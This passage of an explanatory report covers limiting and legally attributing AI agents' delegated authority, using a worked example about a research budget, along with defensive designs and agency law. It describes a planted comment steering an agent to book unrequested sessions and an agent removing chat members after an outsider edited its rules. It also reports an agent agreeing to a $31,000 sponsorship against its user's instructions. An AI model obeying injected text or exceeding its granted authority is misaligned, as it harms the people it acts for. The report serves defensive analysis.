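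A checker also needs to receive the limits it should enforce. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system converts this permission into a credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential, which would let the agent send anything to anyone. A similar problem would arise if the facility's software converted Alice's "microscope time" into "purchases".

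Keeping keys outside the model, as Karp proposes in section 3, works well with these checks. In one system that Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a precise description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches it. The agent can still ask the custodian for a permitted booking on the wrong day. The best way to prevent the microscope from going unused is probably for Bob's agent to show him the booking before making it.

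### Following an instruction back to its source

The comment in the study's notes would do less harm if the software recorded where it came from. Surapani and colleagues propose labeling everything that enters the model's context by its source, such as a user instruction, a retrieved document or an old memory. The checker could then verify that the source of a request has the authority to make it.

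Zhou and Zhang separate information that helps an agent choose within its permission from information that would widen the permission. An agent may use a trusted directory to find the address of a recipient the user has already approved. It may not copy in somebody else because a document suggests it, even if the document is relevant to the task. Similarly, Bob's agent can use the calendar to find the date when the samples arrive, but a comment in the notes can't authorize a session.

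CaMeL, a research system that both reviews describe, builds this separation into the agent. It plans from the user's request alone and handles outside text only as data, so the text cannot add steps to the plan even if it misleads the model. With this design, the stranger's comment could not create a booking that Bob never requested, but it might still supply a wrong date for one he did request.

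The labels are easy to lose. If Bob's agent saves a summary of the notes, next week it may treat the comment as background knowledge. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent agreed to follow rules in a document that an outsider could still edit, and after the outsider changed them, it removed several people from the group's chat server. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants that deal with people besides their user, also lists tracking authorisation and origin through to the final action as an unresolved problem.

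### Limits on a whole session

Checking each action separately does not prevent a combination of permitted actions from causing harm. Bob's agent is allowed to read the dataset and add meetings to the calendar, so it could paste donors' records into a meeting description, where everyone on the study would see them. A rule covering the whole session could prevent this, for example by requiring the agent to get new approval before writing anywhere once it has read the dataset.

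Zhou and Zhang mention Bounded Agents, a system that tracks each session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if someone has forbidden the right combinations and the system decides on actions one at a time. Simple budgets also help. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider got two agents to keep replying to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A cap on messages would have ended the exchange on the first day.

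A budget works for limiting money and messages because a program can count them. It works less well for limiting what an agent can infer. Alice could limit Bob's agent to 50 donor records, but one record and one calendar entry are enough to identify a donor.

### Which requirements existing tools meet

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources against seven requirements. Their ratings are judgements about published work, so an undocumented system might do better.

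| Requirement | What existing tools achieve | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a person | Good coverage within one organisation | A chain that every organisation involved can verify |
| State what each delegation covers | Structured permissions for operations and resources | A shared vocabulary for tasks |
| Narrow authority at each step | Complete in capability systems, within their own scope | A way to check this between different systems |
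| Limit what permitted steps add up to | Partial at best | A bound on the total use of information for a task |
| End authority in time | Credentials that expire by the clock | Expiry when the task ends or changes |
| Check every action independently | Several working research systems, and full control of resources on a single machine | A standard that makes every action pass a check |
| Keep records that nobody can quietly alter | Good foundations within one organisation | Matching records between organisations |

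Zhou and Zhang find mechanisms for writing restrictions, delegating authority, checking actions and tracking data, but combining these so that a restriction keeps its meaning throughout is still an open problem. They also want evaluations to examine both what an agent did and what unauthorised effects remained possible. A credential for all of Alice's purchases is still too broad even if Bob's agent behaves well with it for a month.

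The seven requirements are hardest to meet in a situation like Alice and Bob's. Surapani and colleagues rate a hypothetical workflow between two organisations that share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or logs, and find that it meets none of them. Alice and Bob could do better if the facility accepted signed chains like those in section 3, but they would still have no general way to limit the combined effect of permitted steps.

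### False assurance and limited damage

Some of these findings suggest that credentials could make people less careful. Surapani and colleagues consider an action with no credential less dangerous than one that has a valid credential but cannot be traced to a person's task, because the second looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, favour shared ledgers for agents' identities and permissions, but accept that a ledger cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or an action is safe.

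A credential doesn't have to predict conduct to be worth having. If Bob's agent had Alice's password, the comment in the notes could have cost her anything her account can buy. With her grant, she can lose at most 2,000 euros, provided the facility tracks the total. The records also lead back to Bob. The evidence on overstepping is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, and a data store that refuses changes and downloads would have stopped some of them. Their 19.2 per cent figure is a better guide to how agents behave where the limits leave them a choice.

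This reply is convincing about the money but weaker about the dataset, where a good log only helps Alice find out afterwards how the donors' names leaked. She should use narrower permissions for the dataset and remove the names from the calendar.

False assurance also depends on what people see when a check succeeds. If the facility's screen shows "trusted agent", its staff may assume that somebody has assessed how the agent behaves. The message "Acts for Bob, may spend up to 2,000 euros of Alice's budget" would be more accurate and give staff a reason to ring Bob about an odd booking.

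## When an agent's use of a credential binds a person in law

If nobody phones Bob and the unusual booking goes through, Alice, Bob or the facility will have to pay for it. Which of them pays depends mainly on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains official text from the Restatement, a summary of these rules that US courts often follow. Alice and Bob pay in euros, so a European country's law, which may differ in its details, would probably govern a real dispute between them.

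Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Credentials imitate several ideas from agency law.

| Legal idea | Meaning | Closest thing in the joint study |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act | Alice's email to Bob |
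| Apparent authority | A third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority | A grant from Alice that the facility reads |
| Ratification | The principal adopts an unauthorised act afterwards | Alice accepts a booking she never permitted |
| Power of attorney | A document states the agent's authority | Alice's signed grant |

Alice's email could give Bob actual authority to spend 2,000 euros without the facility knowing. A signed grant can create both actual and apparent authority, since Bob holds it and the facility reads it.

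Actual authority can also be wider than the list of actions in a credential. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes the rule that actual authority includes acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone asked to repair brakes presumably doesn't need separate permission to use a particular socket, but couldn't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. If the facility adds a small compulsory cleaning fee, Bob probably has authority to pay it, even if the software checking Alice's grant rejects the payment.

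### Software as an instrument

Bob's AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because only a person, including a company, can be one. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Legal agents have duties such as acting loyally, keeping the principal's secrets and staying within their authority. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI systems cannot fulfil these duties and that the threat of liability does not deter them. It also argues that the law's two-party model of principal and agent doesn't fit AI agents, because trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape their behaviour. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists and lawyers both know how to deal with incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties.

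Other rules therefore have to connect the software's acts to a person. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms or knew what the programs did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, but TinyFish, an AI company, points out in its newsletter that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. Neither statute determines which person has to pay.

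UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* covers this more directly. UNCITRAL is the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, and the model law, the subject of a General Assembly resolution in December 2024, is a template that countries can enact. It has three main rules on attribution:

- If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies.
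- Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to avoid attribution.

UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional exception. Under it, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

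*United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a start-up founder, asked an AI agent to help him get a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Against his instructions, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship, which Heyneman said he couldn't afford. Under the model law's general rules, his surprise alone would not release him from the agreement. The optional exception would help him only if the seller should have realised that he didn't expect the agreement, which would be hard to show if companies routinely buy such sponsorships.

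According to the joint study, the model law attributes the software's orders only to Bob, because he uses the software. Agency law then determines whether those orders bind Alice, with Bob as her agent.

This assumes that Alice may commit the budget. If the money belongs to her university, she is the university's agent and Bob would be a subagent. Under the Restatement, she could appoint him only if she had authority to do so, and she would be responsible to the university for his conduct.

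### Who pays for an order of 2,600 euros

Suppose Bob's agent places a single order for 2,600 euros of microscope time. Bob knows about Alice's 2,000-euro limit, but the facility has never seen it.

Bob has no actual authority for this order because he cannot reasonably believe that Alice wants it. The legal test concerns what the agent believed when acting, which is hard to apply if Bob was asleep when his software chose the session. A court would presumably ask what he could reasonably have understood from Alice's email.

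If Bob's software had placed two orders for 1,300 euros each, and Bob had reasonably read Alice's limit as applying to each purchase because she didn't write "in total", he might have had actual authority for both. Alice would then have to pay the full 2,600 euros.

Even if Bob lacked actual authority, the facility can hold Alice to the order if he had apparent authority. According to the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, apparent authority can never arise solely from the supposed agent's acts. The February message, in which the sender merely claimed to have Alice's permission, would therefore not be enough.

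| What the facility saw | Can it hold Alice to the order? | Who probably bears the extra 600 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Only a claim by Bob's agent | No, unless Alice helped to cause the mistake | Bob, or the facility if it can't recover the money from him |
| Alice's grant for instrument time, with no amount | Probably | Bob, or Alice if she can't recover the money from him |
| Alice's grant with a limit of 2,000 euros | Probably not | Bob, or the facility if it can't recover the money from him |

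Bob appears in every row because he owes Alice a duty to stay within his authority. If his order doesn't bind her, the facility may have a claim against him, because a person who makes a contract in someone else's name generally implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. The credential therefore mainly affects who has to recover the money from Bob, and who loses it if he can't pay.

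A readable limit moves that risk from Alice to the facility. In New York, according to the New York State Bar Association (2020), anyone who deals with an agent must make reasonable efforts to find out the actual scope of the agent's authority. A business must act as a person of ordinary prudence who knows that business would. If most facilities' software reads spending limits, a facility that ignores one will have trouble defending itself. A limit in a format nobody else in the trade uses would protect Alice less.

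The facility may even lose its claim to the first 2,000 euros if the court treats the order as an indivisible purchase outside Bob's authority.

A readable limit is less useful when Bob's agent uses several suppliers. Suppose the agent has already spent 1,400 euros elsewhere and now orders 1,200 euros of microscope time. The total is again 2,600 euros, but a facility that reads "2,000 euros in total" sees only its own order, which is under the limit. The facility may well be acting reasonably if it accepts the order, unless the credential also lets it check the remaining balance.

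Alice can be liable even if she has shown the facility nothing. If she learns that Bob's agent is telling facilities it has her unlimited approval, and she takes no reasonable steps to correct this, a facility that justifiably relies on the claim to its detriment can hold her responsible under what the Restatement calls estoppel. A private limit also gives her little protection if the agent orders in Bob's name and the facility doesn't know that he is acting for her. She cannot rely on instructions that gave him less authority than the facility would reasonably have expected if it had known about her.

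### If Alice decides to keep the booking

Alice may decide the extra microscope time was worth the money and ratify the purchase. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming another person's earlier act, which then has the same effect as if that other person had acted with actual authority. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as a unilateral expression of assent, so Alice wouldn't need a new agreement with Bob.

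Alice can ratify the order only if she knows what she is accepting. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* cites a California case in which the court required the principal to know all the material facts, whether the ratification was express or implied. It also quotes the rule that a principal cannot split a transaction. If Alice knows what the order cost and uses all the images, she may have ratified it, and she can't keep the images from the extra session while refusing to pay for it.

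The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge. A log showing that Alice's own AI agent filed the receipt would not prove that she made such a decision, or even that she saw the price.

### If the facility doesn't know about a revocation

Suppose the order is for only 600 euros, but Alice has revoked the grant without telling the facility. Under the Restatement, Bob's actual authority ends when he has notice of the revocation. His apparent authority continues as long as the facility can reasonably believe he still has permission. If Alice has told only Bob, she may therefore have to pay the facility and recover the 600 euros from him.

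If Alice changes the grant's entry on a status list and tells nobody, Bob may keep his actual authority until he has notice, even though services have started refusing his agent. It isn't obvious that a refusal received by his software would count as notice to him, so Alice has another reason to send him a message when she ends the grant.

If the credential includes an address for checking its status, the facility's position is weaker if it never checks. But if the credential allows the facility to rely on an answer for five minutes, and it checked three minutes before accepting the order, its belief seems reasonable even though the answer was out of date. A clear rule in the credential about how long the facility can rely on an answer would help both sides.

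Authority can also end without revocation. If the funder cancels the study and Bob ought to realise that Alice would no longer want the booking, his actual authority ends. It also ends if he learns that Alice has died. In either case, the signed grant would still pass every check until it expired or someone updated its status.

### Linking credentials to legal authority

Organisations could reduce some of this uncertainty by recording who may commit their money. Blackburn and colleagues propose a record meant to show this for both people and AI agents. In one of their examples, a company authorises its finance director, Jane, to approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver required above $25,000. She may let a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

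When the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, Jane and a second authorised person must approve that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next payment. Approval from someone without the necessary authority doesn't make a payment valid, however strong the biometric check.

Changes to a grant add new entries and leave the old ones in place, so an auditor can check what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. In the joint study, such a record could show that the 2,000-euro limit already existed when Bob's agent placed the order, which would be good evidence about actual authority. It would be less useful against a claim of apparent authority, which depends on what the facility could see.

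Blackburn and colleagues accept that their system cannot prevent collusion or stop an authorised person from approving a fraudulent invoice. They also do not guarantee that a court will enforce a transaction, admit the records as evidence or allocate liability in a particular way. Their company sells the system, so these admissions are more informative than the company's promise of "provable" authority.

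The European Union's digital identity wallet could eventually carry official evidence of a person's right to represent someone else. The EU's 2024 regulation on these wallets requires member states to let accredited issuers check a list of attributes against public records, where such records exist. The list includes powers and mandates to represent people or companies. This would work for a company director whose powers appear in a public register. Alice's email to Bob appears in no such register, so an issuer would have nothing official to check. A mandate credential would also name Bob as the representative, so he would still have to delegate to his software separately.

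The Legal Context Protocol is meant to let AI agents find and verify the legal terms that apply to their transaction, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* The association announced the protocol with Integra Ledger, a technology company, in June 2026 in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The Paypers reports that the protocol's backers say agreements between two AI agents typically lack verifiable terms, a defined legal jurisdiction and a clear way to seek a remedy.

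If such terms were attached to the microscope order, everyone could at least tell which cancellation rules applied and where to bring a complaint. But the terms would not show that Bob had authority to accept them for Alice. If he exceeded his authority by placing the order, she might object to the arbitration clause on the same ground. The association provides arbitration services, so it has a commercial interest in contracts that send disputes to arbitration.

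Businesses may also get standard contract terms for automated dealings. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted a set for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The draft of 28 May still needed the institute's approval. It covers contracts between businesses, so it would fit the two universities and the facility better than Alice and Bob as individuals.

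### When a business refuses to deal with an agent

A business can refuse to accept an agent's authority even when Alice has clearly granted it. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised personal AI agents on its own website and through travel agencies. In the statement quoted by CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline warned that customers who give such agents their login details risk leaking private data. It added that the agents might buy things, alter accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles when the customer didn't intend it.

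According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, United's revised website terms require prior written permission for automated agents. Its contract with passengers prohibits AI agents from making or changing bookings, even under the traveller's supervision, and allows the airline to cancel such bookings without notice. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) reports that United will honour bookings that agents made before 11 November.

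United has a stronger legal argument about check-in. Passengers must declare that their bags contain no prohibited items, and United says this needs a human acknowledgement. Under the Restatement, if the law doesn't allow a person to delegate an act, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the person's own, even if the agent has a perfect credential from them.

The argument doesn't explain a ban on booking, for which security and commercial control seem to matter more. Travel Noire quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying, "I don't want to create another middleman."

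Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, described a more selective approach in an interview reported by Shaikh in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. He said that Delta can identify agents when they approach and will respond to those looking for fares. But he said of a customer called Lisa, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." He said Delta would only allow Lisa to do things it knows she wants to do, such as checking in for a flight.

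A delegation credential could help with Bastian's difficulty, because it can link an agent to a customer and show what the customer permits. United's rule also requires the airline's permission. Other businesses are similarly divided over AI agents. The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it.

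### What Alice and Bob could settle by contract

In a dispute over the 2,600 euros, a signed grant can show that Alice's key was used to sign a text with a 2,000-euro limit. Receipts can show what Bob's agent ordered, and a saved status answer can show what the facility knew about the grant. A court or arbitrator would still have to decide what Bob could reasonably have understood and whether the facility did enough to check his authority.

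Alice could avoid some of these arguments by signing a contract with Bob beforehand. It could state that the limit applies to all purchases together and that he will repay any excess, though his promise to repay protects her only if he has the money.

An agreement with the facility would be safer for larger sums. It could provide that an order counts as Alice's only if her grant covers it, the remaining balance is high enough and the facility has checked the grant's status in the last five minutes. UNCITRAL's model law would recognise such a procedure, since it gives priority to the parties' agreement. The facility might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a deposit or Alice's promise to pay for every order that passes the checks, even a mistaken one.
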